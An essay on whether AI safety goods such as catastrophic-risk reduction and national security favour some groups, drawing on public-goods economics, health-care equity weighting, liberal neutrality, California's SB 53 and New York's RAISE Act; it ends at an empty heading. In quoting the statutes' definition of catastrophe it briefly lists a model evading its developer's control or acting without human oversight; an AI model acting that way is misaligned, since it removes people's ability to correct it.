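# Whether AI Safety Goods Such as Catastrophic Risk Reduction and National Security Are Distributively Neutral

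## Shared goods and three meanings of neutrality

AI safety measures are the tests, rules and restrictions that companies and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. These measures cost money, delay products and rule out some uses of the technology, so the people who propose them have to justify them, and very often they do so by saying that everyone gains. An AI safety good is a benefit that someone offers to justify such a measure. A good is distributively neutral if it does not favour some groups over others. Whether AI safety goods are neutral in this sense is an open question, because a benefit can reach everyone and still help some people far more than others, or help them at other people's expense.

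The argument mainly concerns two goods. The first is lower catastrophic risk, meaning a lower chance of an event that kills or ruins very many people at once. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by AI experts and public figures, states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models, citing the risks of losing control of AI systems, of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of economic disruption. On the eve of a UN summit on AI governance in Geneva, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the summit's central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely and fairly. A report from the Oxford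 Martin School examines AI safety as a global public good. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes the strongest claim of shared interest, that on preventing an AI takeover "the interests of all the countries are aligned".

National security, the other good, often appears in the same documents. Amodei wants a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China. His essay therefore appeals to both a good for humanity and a good for one alliance, and only the first is presented as including everyone. President Trump rejected the slowdown altogether, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

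### Public goods, club goods and the common good

Economists give "shared" an exact meaning. In 1954 Paul Samuelson described goods that everyone enjoys in common, where one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a separate criterion, whether anyone can be excluded from using the good. The two criteria yield four classes of goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates with examples like these.

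| | Someone can shut others out | No one can shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: food, clothes | Common-pool resource: fish stocks |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: national defence |

A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can be excluded from using. When an army defends Sally, it takes no defence away from her neighbour Bob, and she could not stop it from defending him. A club good also serves many people at once, but its providers can exclude outsiders. Changes in technology or law can turn one kind of good into the other. Radio was a public good until digital technology made it practical to exclude listeners. A method for detecting dangerous AI models would be a club good while its inventors shared it only with partners,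 and a public good once they published it.

People also cannot opt out of a public good. They want different amounts of defence, but they all get the amount the state produces. The definition of a public good specifies who has access to it, but not how much each person values it or pays for it.

The philosopher's common good differs from the economist's public good, though people often confuse the two in everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* entry, the common good consists of the facilities and interests that members of a community have a special obligation to care about because of their relationship to one another. A family home is part of a family's common good because the family bond requires its members to look after it. A common good is therefore something each member has reason to want as a member, and that reason can hold even when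 the private benefit is small. Support for universities and the arts can qualify, although many citizens never use either. National defence also qualifies, and it is the economist's standard example of a public good. *An economic analysis of the philosophical common good* classified eight philosophical versions of the idea by the economist's criteria and found that four were public goods, three were club goods, from which a community can exclude outsiders, and one was a common-pool resource.

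The difference between a public good and a common good matters for both AI safety goods. A lower risk of human extinction is about as pure a public good as there is, since nobody can be excluded from the benefit. It is less clearly a common good, because that would require all human beings to have a relationship that gives them duties to one another like those between fellow citizens. An advocate who doubts that such a relationship exists can still appeal to the total welfare of humanity, but that standard is impartial and does not depend on membership. National security has the opposite problem. Fellow citizens clearly have the required relationship, but it gives people in other countries no reason to want the good.

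### Neutral weighting

The phrase "distributive neutrality" comes from debates over rationing health care. Health planners compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, that each would add. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state half as good counts as half. Planners who aim only for the largest total assume that it doesn't matter who receives the QALYs, and writers on the ethics of health care named this the assumption of distributive neutrality. In *The relative societal value of health gains to different beneficiaries*, Dolan, Edlin and Tsuchiya (2008) give it as a slogan, "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", and call it the de facto standard in economic evaluation. Neutral weighting extends the idea to benefits of any kind, so that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

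An example from Dolan and colleagues shows what neutral weighting commits planners to. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In one outcome, everyone lives 60 years in full health. In the other, people in one group live 65 such years and people in the other group live 56. Neutral weighting favours the unequal outcome because 65 and 56 add up to 121, while 60 and 60 add up to 120. Anyone who prefers the equal outcome, or thinks the two are equally good, has rejected neutral weighting.

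Many people are willing to give up some total benefit for a better spread when researchers ask them. In group sessions with 15 members of the British public, Dolan and colleagues found participants willing to accept less than the largest total for reasons such as a patient's age or quality of life without treatment. In a further study, with 42 people, fewer were willing to favour a priority group when that meant losing 500 QALYs across a thousand patients than when it meant losing 100. The samples are small, and they show this willingness more than they show any agreed rate of exchange. The findings still matter for policy because, as *Resource allocation, social values and the QALY* (Schwappach, 2002) notes, most health economists think public preferences should play a major role in deciding how to distribute scarce resources. Economists who want to include such preferences in their calculations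 use equity weights, multipliers that make a benefit count for more when a worse-off person receives it.

Giving every unit of benefit equal weight is neutral only about the units someone has chosen to count. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are egalitarian in that they take no account of race, sex or intelligence. But suppose a treatment gives ten more years to a person in full health and ten more years to a person whose disability puts their quality score at 0.6. The first gain counts as ten QALYs and the second as six, so the disabled person's life counts for less even though every QALY has the same weight. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, by John, Millum and Wasserman, addresses the charge that this is discriminatory. Scoring both gains at ten would remove the difference, but a year at 0.6 would then be worth as much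 as a year at 1.0, and curing the disability would seem to add nothing. The paper discusses this problem as the "QALY trap".

### Neutral incidence

In public finance, incidence is how benefits and costs actually fall on different groups. A shopkeeper who pays a sales tax to the treasury may have recovered it from customers through higher prices, so tax returns alone do not show who bore the cost. Incidence is neutral when no group gets a markedly larger or smaller net benefit than the others.

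The standard test for supplying a public good is whether its total value exceeds its cost, and a good can pass while leaving some people worse off. Suppose a radio station costs 150, and Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for it. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost evenly, each comes out 25 ahead. Now suppose Bob values the station at 190 and Sally at 10. The total is still 200, so the station still passes, but an even split leaves Bob 115 ahead and Sally 65 behind. The station is as much a public good as before, and Sally can listen whenever she likes. She would come out ahead only if the cost were divided differently, for example by Lindahl shares, which set each person's payment in proportion to their benefit.

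Where people live can affect how much they benefit from a public good as much as their tastes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods notes that most of them do not affect everyone in a large community equally. Fire crews in Lower Manhattan do not protect the Bronx, and a playground serves nearby families with young children but may be a nuisance to the people next door. AI safeguards also affect people unequally, on a smaller scale. In its Public Benefit Report, quoted in Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Anthropic concedes that the safeguards that keep attackers from exploiting its models sometimes block defenders and researchers as well. The company's programme for verifying legitimate users can take days or weeks to review a case. These safeguards may make everyone a little safer, but security researchers waiting for clearance bear a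 burden that other people do not.

### Neutral justification

The remaining sense comes from a long argument in political philosophy about how a liberal state should treat citizens who disagree over how to live. Will Kymlicka's answer is that the state should neither reward nor penalise particular conceptions of the good life, and should provide a framework within which people can pursue different ones. That leaves open which part of a policy has to be neutral, and Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates four candidates:

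- Neutrality of aim rules out policies whose purpose is to make one way of life more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification rules out policies whose fundamental reason is a judgment that one way of life is worth more or less than others.
- Neutrality of effects requires that a policy, together with any offsetting measures, leave rival ways of life equally successful.
- Neutrality of treatment requires the state to give each way of life an equivalent measure of help or hindrance, whatever comes of it afterwards.

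Patten defends the last of these. His example is a sports field that a local authority opens to any team. If hundreds of residents play softball and a handful play cricket, the cricketers may never have enough players for a team, but the authority has treated both games alike.

These principles concern ways of life, whereas the question about AI safety goods concerns groups of people. In Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality*, Kevin Vallier argues that neutrality between persons is what matters, because persons have central moral importance, and that debates about neutral views, aims and effects miss this. If this idea is extended to groups, a measure has a neutral justification when the reasons given for it do not presuppose that some groups' interests matter more than others'. A stricter version requires that each person have a sufficient reason of their own to comply. The blog essay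 *a political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012) adopts that version and accepts that laws may have very unequal effects and still be neutral, so long as the state can justify them publicly.

Patten's account also offers probably the best philosophical case for calling safety neutral. Some services help with almost any way of life. A city that sends fire engines to a synagogue helps the synagogue, but it does the same for every other building, and people of all convictions want their buildings not to burn. Staying alive is a generic good of this kind if anything is, so a government that lowers the risk of catastrophe can say, with some justification, that it takes nobody's side. The argument covers the state's reasons for providing the service and the terms on which it offers it, but not how many fire engines reach which streets or how quickly.

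### One flood wall

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 8,000 live on the east bank of a river and 2,000 on the west. Each resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. The council can afford one wall, which would cut that risk to 1 in 10,000 for the people behind it. A wall on the east bank would prevent an average of 7.2 deaths a year, and a wall on the west bank would prevent 1.8. The council counts every life equally, builds on the east bank, and charges every resident the same tax.

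The decision to build the wall is neutral in its weighting and its justification. The reason given is that fewer people will drown, and people on either bank can accept that without thinking lives on the other bank are worth less. Its incidence is lopsided, because the east bank gets all of the protection while the west bank pays a fifth of the cost and keeps its full risk. If the wall pushes floodwater across the river, the west bank will be worse protected than before. Counting every life equally produced this lopsided incidence, because that rule favours the place where more people live.

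The other combinations are possible too. If the council had found money for two walls and given deaths among poorer residents one and a half times the usual weight, reasoning that poor families recover worse from a loss, its weighting would not have been neutral. Rich and poor alike might still accept that reason, and both banks could still have come out equally well. Or a mayor might build both walls on equal terms, counting all lives equally, but only because members of the mayor's own church live on each side. The justification would then be partisan, even though nobody would lose by the decision.

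Objections to Amodei's essay divide in the same way. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, so he largely accepts the reason for slowing down. He objects that Anthropic's chief executive is a poor choice to set the pace because the company is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection concerns incidence and who decides. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, challenged the justification, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Evidence that answered one of these objections would therefore not answer the other.

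### Why a breach is not yet an injustice

A failure of neutrality does not settle the moral question in any of the three senses. Incidence is the clearest case, because if unequal effects were enough to make a policy unjust, almost no policy would be just. Patten points out that almost every policy has unequal effects, including those liberals are proudest of. Basic liberties make it harder to sustain ways of life that depend on people having no alternative, and a fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes compensation for either.

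Departing from neutral weighting can be fairer than keeping to it. A planner might deliberately give extra weight to the sickest patients, and the people Dolan and colleagues questioned were often willing to do the same. Patten treats his own principle of neutrality as a strong reason that other considerations can outweigh, even though breaches of neutral justification look the hardest to excuse. Neutral reasons also do not guarantee fairness. A state that establishes one church because it expects this to bring social stability has not relied on any judgment about which religion is true, but it still disadvantages members of every other church.

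Patten judges a departure from neutrality by how heavily it weighs on the people it disfavours, how important the competing aim is, and whether the state could reach that aim in another way. People on the west bank have a weak complaint if a second wall would bankrupt the town, but a much stronger one if it would be cheap or if the first wall sends the river into their streets.

The kind of good also matters. Patten draws on John Rawls's benefit criterion, which says that people should pay for a good in proportion to what they get from it. Rawls applied it to discretionary extras in a society whose background distribution is already just. A town that taxes everyone for an expensive lacrosse ground violates the criterion, and people who dislike lacrosse have a real grievance. The criterion does not cover goods that a just society needs, and citizens may have to pay more for these than they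 personally gain. Protection from catastrophe seems much more like a fire service than a lacrosse ground. This helps defenders of safety measures, but only if the measure does protect people from catastrophe and those who lose out have no reason to reject the distribution it starts from.

Regulation often leaves it unclear who must make these judgments. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examined the European Commission's draft of the AI Act and argued that values such as fairness and the common good have several legitimate interpretations. To apply these values, regulators must choose an interpretation, decide how to combine different risks and set the level of risk that people must accept. The draft divided those decisions among several actors. Most providers of high-risk systems would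 have made some of these choices when assessing their own conformity with the rules.

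## How lists of common goods decide whose risks count

Regulators who want to protect something everyone values must first decide what that includes. The answer may be a set of philosophical goods, a legal definition of catastrophe or the remit of a public institute, and it helps determine which risks get money, staff and legal duties. Whoever draws up such a list makes at least six choices that can favour some groups over others: which items to include, how broadly to describe each one, how severe a harm must be before it counts, whether to measure severity in deaths or in money, whose losses to count, and whether the losses must come from a single incident. These choices come before any weighing of the listed items, so even neutral weighting leaves out harms that are not on the list.

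### Objective lists in philosophy

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds. In hedonistic theories, this depends on the quality of a person's experiences, and in desire-fulfilment theories, on whether people get what they want. In objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things included knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things included being betrayed, deceived or deprived of liberty. He gave these as illustrations and did not defend them as a complete list.

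The objective approach suits safety policy because people can benefit from protection they have never asked for. Someone who has never heard of engineered pathogens is still better off if nobody releases one. But the approach also gives whoever writes the list a good deal of power, because if people object that it omits what matters most to them, the writer can reply that wanting something does not make it good for them.

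John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion, and practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to live). He held that all seven are equally fundamental and cannot be ranked on a common scale. Protection from an AI catastrophe falls under life. A follower of Finnis can work on that good alone, much as a scholar can devote a career to knowledge, but cannot justify the choice by saying that life objectively outranks friendship or knowledge. An AI system that deceives people on a large scale also damages basic goods, even if nobody dies.

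John Rawls wanted a list of goods that people with very different ideas of the good life could share. His primary goods are things citizens need whatever else they want: basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He classed health and intelligence separately, as natural goods, which institutions influence but do not directly control. So even a list designed to be fair to everyone treats two people with the same income and liberties as equally well off when one of them is seriously ill.

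Rawls also described the political values that citizens can appeal to when they argue about fundamental matters. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he took examples from the preamble to the United States Constitution, including justice, domestic tranquillity, the general welfare and the common defence. National security is therefore among the reasons citizens owe one another. But Rawls put equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity under justice, and he expected citizens to strike a reasonable balance among all the political values at stake. An official who cites the common defence must still weigh it against the other values.

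### Which items enter, and how broadly

The same choices arise in AI policy. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares seven ways of presenting AI or AI safety as a global public good. Its table lists a "core universal good" for each one. For technical safety, the good is safe and controllable AI systems; for human agency, autonomy and dignity; and for development infrastructure, an equitable capacity to develop AI.

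The table also lists what each good would free people from. Algorithmic discrimination appears under human agency, and digital divides appear under development infrastructure. The entries under technical safety are uncontrolled AI systems, catastrophic failures and systemic risks. A government that adopted only the technical-safety row and called it "AI safety" would drop discrimination from its list without arguing that discrimination matters less. Who helps write such a list can affect which risks it includes. Participants at a December 2024 workshop first suggested three of the seven framings, including human agency.

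The broadest entry in the table, AI systems "serving the interests of humanity", has a different problem. It leaves out nobody's risk, but it doesn't help an official choose between risks. "Safe and controllable" is more useful as an instruction, but it is also easier to satisfy while people are still being harmed. For example, a welfare agency may have full control of software that wrongly refuses someone's claim.

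Two entries in the table go further, stating that safety protocols benefit all users equally and that protecting human agency benefits everyone equally. Both are in the column for non-rivalry, which means that one person's use leaves as much for others, and the report gives no measurements of how much each person gains. Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious in the main text. They cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that international frameworks can look neutral while serving powerful states, and they warn that developing countries without a voice in AI safety could miss out on the early benefits and the later decisions. They present their framings as material for discussion and do not endorse any one of them.

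In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute, signalling a narrower list of risks. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. People whom biased systems treat unfairly lost a possible advocate with access to the most advanced models. Victims of fraud and abuse gained a clearer place on the agenda, because the government also set up a team to study criminal misuse. Blomquist and colleagues say more generally that presenting AI safety as national security can bring more attention and resources but may narrow the range of risks that governments consider.

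### How severe, and in what unit

Legal definitions make the remaining choices easier to see by putting numbers on them. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, among other duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law concentrates on catastrophe rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

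The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
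- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states started with a higher threshold for deaths and injuries, California in an earlier draft of SB 53 (California State Assembly committee analysis) and New York in the RAISE Act before its amendment (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

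| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| California, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| New York, before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage |
| New York, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |

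Both legislatures halved the casualty threshold, from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and left the damage threshold at $1 billion. This raised the ratio of damage to casualties from $10 million to $20 million a person. The ratio affects which risks trigger legal duties, though lawmakers were not estimating the value of a statistical life, as economists do. The casualty threshold also treats death and serious injury alike, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies, while one that kills 50 does not unless it also destroys enough property.

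The number of people who must lose their homes before a disaster reaches the $1 billion property threshold depends on what those homes are worth. The threshold equals 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each, or 100,000 homes worth $10,000 each. If four people live in each home, that is 8,000 people in an expensive district or 400,000 in a poor one. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack opened a dam and destroyed 50,000 of the cheaper homes, but the residents escaped with few injuries. The damage would be $500 million, half the threshold, even though 25 times as many households would be homeless as in an expensive district that just reached it.

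Supporters of the definition can reasonably reply that it counts deaths and injuries the same way for rich and poor, that a dam failure would probably destroy roads and power lines as well as homes, and that property damage is fairly easy to estimate and check. But neither law includes a third threshold for the number of people who lose their homes or applies equity weights to the losses of poorer households, either of which could have reduced the tilt.

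Both laws avoid one obvious bias towards the wealthy by not counting a fall in the value of company shares as property damage. Without that exclusion, bad news about an AI company could cause more than $1 billion in qualifying losses within minutes, mostly to investors.

Not every duty depends on the severity threshold. Under AGORA's text of the California law, developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. The two states also differ in how easily they can revisit the list. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of an advanced model and its developers, but that review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office must publish annual reports from 2028 that include any changes it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the definition of catastrophe.

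### Whose losses, and over how long

Neither law limits its count to residents of the state, so a death in Lagos would count as much as one in Los Angeles. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but it places no such limit on the victims.

Both definitions leave out risks from lawful federal government activity. If a federal agency lawfully used an advanced model in a military operation, any resulting deaths would not count, however many there were. Legislators may have had a constitutional reason for this, since states have little power to regulate the federal government. Even so, the definitions cover people at risk from federal power less well than people at risk from a criminal with the same model.

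The single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up slowly. Imagine that a faulty AI system for setting drug doses kills five patients in each of 40 hospitals over two years. These 200 deaths are four times the threshold, but each hospital might reasonably treat its own cases as separate incidents. The system would also have to do one of the three things on the statute's list, and ordinary error is not among them. The same goes for a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants one at a time. A rule about single incidents helps people who face sudden disasters more than people who face many small harms from the same source.

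Even someone who cares only about human extinction has reason to worry about this rule. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, in which an advanced system causes sudden ruin, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. A regulator who looked only for single large events could miss many of the smaller disruptions that lead to an accumulative catastrophe.

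*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) also centres its criticism on slow harms. Liz Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how the system interacts with the institutions that use it and the society around it. International safety work mostly measures model risks, such as whether a system can deceive people or help with a biological attack. Orembo accepts that these deserve serious attention, but argues that many of the harms Africans already face come from deployment. Her examples include credit scores that shut informal workers out of borrowing, digital identity schemes that people cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions that people cannot appeal.

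The same model can be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Orembo cites a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides. A test of whether the model could help build a weapon would probably miss that error, because testers seldom include the languages in which it happens. She adds that people who write safety rules often assume working institutions. A company's published risk report may do little to protect people in a country where courts, regulators and journalists are too weak to act on it.

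A list of common goods can count every human life in its definitions and still miss many people in practice, because nobody gathers evidence about the risks they face. Countries that cannot test imported AI systems depend on tests that other countries designed for themselves. Kenya has joined the international network of AI safety institutes, but few other countries in the Global South take part. Orembo therefore proposes a regional African Union institute that could pool scarce expertise and test systems in African languages and conditions.

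Her essay makes a strong case that current testing leaves a gap, but it does not estimate how many people deployment failures injure or impoverish. It therefore cannot show that these harms outweigh a small chance of global catastrophe. That comparison would require evidence that, by her account, nobody is collecting.

### Should catastrophe define AI safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the trouble lies in how researchers define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* defends the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers say they accept something like this, but the paper argues that in practice they often follow a Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the field mainly for very large harms from future systems. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with a broad definition about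 accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's main research programmes have in common and whether it helps reduce harm from AI.

They argue that catastrophe is a poor dividing line for explanatory purposes. Most technical safety research involves experiments on existing systems, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both kinds of text, so a researcher who works on one problem may well learn something about the other.

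They compare how research communities organised around different definitions reduce harm. A community devoted to future catastrophes gives low priority to work on present harms before assessing its merits, and leaves experts on those harms out of policy discussions. It also favours insiders. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only the team that already believed in catastrophic risk would think to present its results as relevant to future systems. AI companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting effective regulation now.

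Some may worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work does. They doubt that it does, but their argument for the broad definition does not depend on this.

Part of the argument, however, follows almost directly from its assumptions. The broad community chooses projects solely by how much harm each is expected to prevent, while the narrow community faces an extra restriction, so the broad community would prevent more harm if it could judge this accurately. But real funders cannot easily compare a small reduction in the chance of extinction with a large reduction in unfair loan decisions, and a specialised field might do better because its members know how to judge one another's work. Even with every harm on its list,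 the broad community would still have to decide how severe each harm is, in what unit, and to whom before it could compare projects.

### The defence of a short list

Like Patten's case for fire services, the case for a short list starts from need, since people of every conviction want to stay alive. Survival would appear on almost any version of Parfit's objective list, if only because everything else on the list depends on it, and it is one of Finnis's seven basic goods. A list of only such goods is neutral because no group has to give up its own values to accept it.

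A short list can also help, because each added item is another judgment that some people may reject. Experts disagree about what makes an algorithm's decisions fair, and citizens disagree about which statements count as misinformation, but hardly anyone disputes that 51 deaths are a serious harm. A legislature that restricts itself to mass casualties can therefore appeal to people who agree on little else. It can also limit the burden on companies. According to the findings in California's law, legislators wanted to track the most serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies.

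Defenders can then point to the division of labour. A coastguard doesn't fight house fires, but this doesn't imply that deaths from them are acceptable. Other agencies deal with fires, and each does better by concentrating on its own work. California's law fits this argument well. Its duties add to those in other laws, and it overrides local rules only where they deal specifically with how developers of advanced models manage catastrophic risk, so it doesn't stop a city from regulating discriminatory hiring software.

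Another reason to single out catastrophe is practical, since prevention matters more when compensation is impossible. Courts can order a company to compensate a person it has wrongly refused a loan. They can do much less after a disaster that kills thousands or bankrupts the company responsible, and nothing after human extinction.

This is a good defence of putting survival on the list, and a reasonable one of letting some institutions specialise in it. But the universal need to stay alive doesn't justify a $1 billion property threshold or a rule about single incidents, which need reasons of their own. An institution also can't defend a narrow remit by pointing to a division of labour if no other institution does the remaining work, which is close to Orembo's complaint. In California, other regulators and courts may take up many of the harms that SB 53 leaves out. In countries with weaker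 institutions, a narrow international safety agenda may provide most of the protection people have against a foreign AI system.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often make the stronger claim that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If that were right, specialising in catastrophe would disadvantage people who suffer other harms, and a narrow list would be less neutral than its defenders suppose.

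Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They surveyed 3,000 people in the United States in February 2024, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 in the United States in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none as a control. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in a single style so that differences in the answers would reflect the content and not the writing. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

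Reading about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause it. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, people who read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. People rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

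In the second study, however, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported p-value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely.

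The experiments suggest that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the same experiments and makes the general claim in its title.

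But the critics are often worried about people who allocate scarce resources. A legislature has limited time, a research funder has a fixed budget, and an institute can run only so many tests. A minister who cares as much about bias as before can still assign every available engineer to work on biological weapons risks. Having people read a few headlines once cannot show what happens to budgets over several years. The British institute's change of remit suggests that priorities can compete within an organisation even when people's worries do not, although a single case does not show how often this happens.

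### How different groups rank the risks

Surveys can show whether the official lists match what people fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. In 2024 surveys, the Pew Research Center found that more than half of American adults were very or extremely concerned that people would lose their jobs to AI, compared with about a quarter of the AI experts surveyed. A little over half of each group was highly concerned about biased decisions by AI.

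These rankings need careful interpretation because a message can fail to mobilise people who believe it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have trouble imagining exponential growth. Questions that do not ask for a ranking can also produce different results. The survey research reviewed in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* found public concern about both existential threats and job losses.

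The message test gives neutrality only partial support. If every demographic group puts extinction last, a law that puts it first does not favor one of those groups over another, but it does favor the priorities of the people who wrote the list over those of most people the law covers. An objective-list theory may justify this, since the public can be wrong about what threatens it, but those writers then have to show that the public is wrong and cannot appeal to what everyone wants. The surveys also leave out many of the people Orembo has in mind. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants only in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Pew asked only Americans about their fears, so neither set of results includes a worker in Nairobi who cannot borrow because of an automated credit score.

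## Why equal supply can bring unequal benefit

Even a complete list of common goods would not show how much each group gains from them. Two people can receive the same protection and benefit very differently, because one has more money to spend on safety or because only one can use what both receive. Economists have studied how money affects the benefit for more than a century, mostly for goods such as defence, policing and clean air. Differences in people's ability to use a good have received less attention, and they may matter more for AI.

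### Samuelson's condition

In his 1954 paper on public goods, Paul Samuelson also worked out how much of one to supply. People who buy bread can each stop when another loaf is no longer worth its price to them. With a public good everybody gets the same amount, so the decision depends on what all of them together would give up for one more unit. Samuelson's condition is that supply should grow until that sum has fallen to the cost of the unit:

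MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is the most that each person would pay for one more unit, and MC is what the unit costs.

In a hypothetical country, two provinces have equal populations, but North is rich and South is poor. A public laboratory tests AI models and publishes the results, and the government must decide how many models it should test each year. Each test costs $60,000. The people of North would together pay $76,000 for the first test and $4,000 less for each one after it. The people of South would together pay $38,000 for the first and $2,000 less for each later one. The tenth test is worth $40,000 to North and $20,000 to South, which together equal its cost. An eleventh would be worth only $54,000 to the two provinces combined, so the laboratory should run ten.

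The condition would also hold at ten tests if the last one were worth $59,000 to North and $1,000 to South, so it cannot show how much either province gains. Samuelson addressed this by assuming a government that could charge each person a separate lump sum and so reach whatever distribution it thought best, as Kaplow (2004) notes in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*. Real governments can't do that, and people's gains depend heavily on how the government raises the money.

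The simplest method is to split the cost evenly. Ten tests cost $600,000, so each province pays $300,000. The tests are worth $580,000 to North and $290,000 to South, based on the sum of what each would have paid for each test. North therefore has a net gain of $280,000, and South has a net loss of $10,000. With each province paying $30,000 per test, North would have wanted twelve tests and South only five.

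### Lindahl shares

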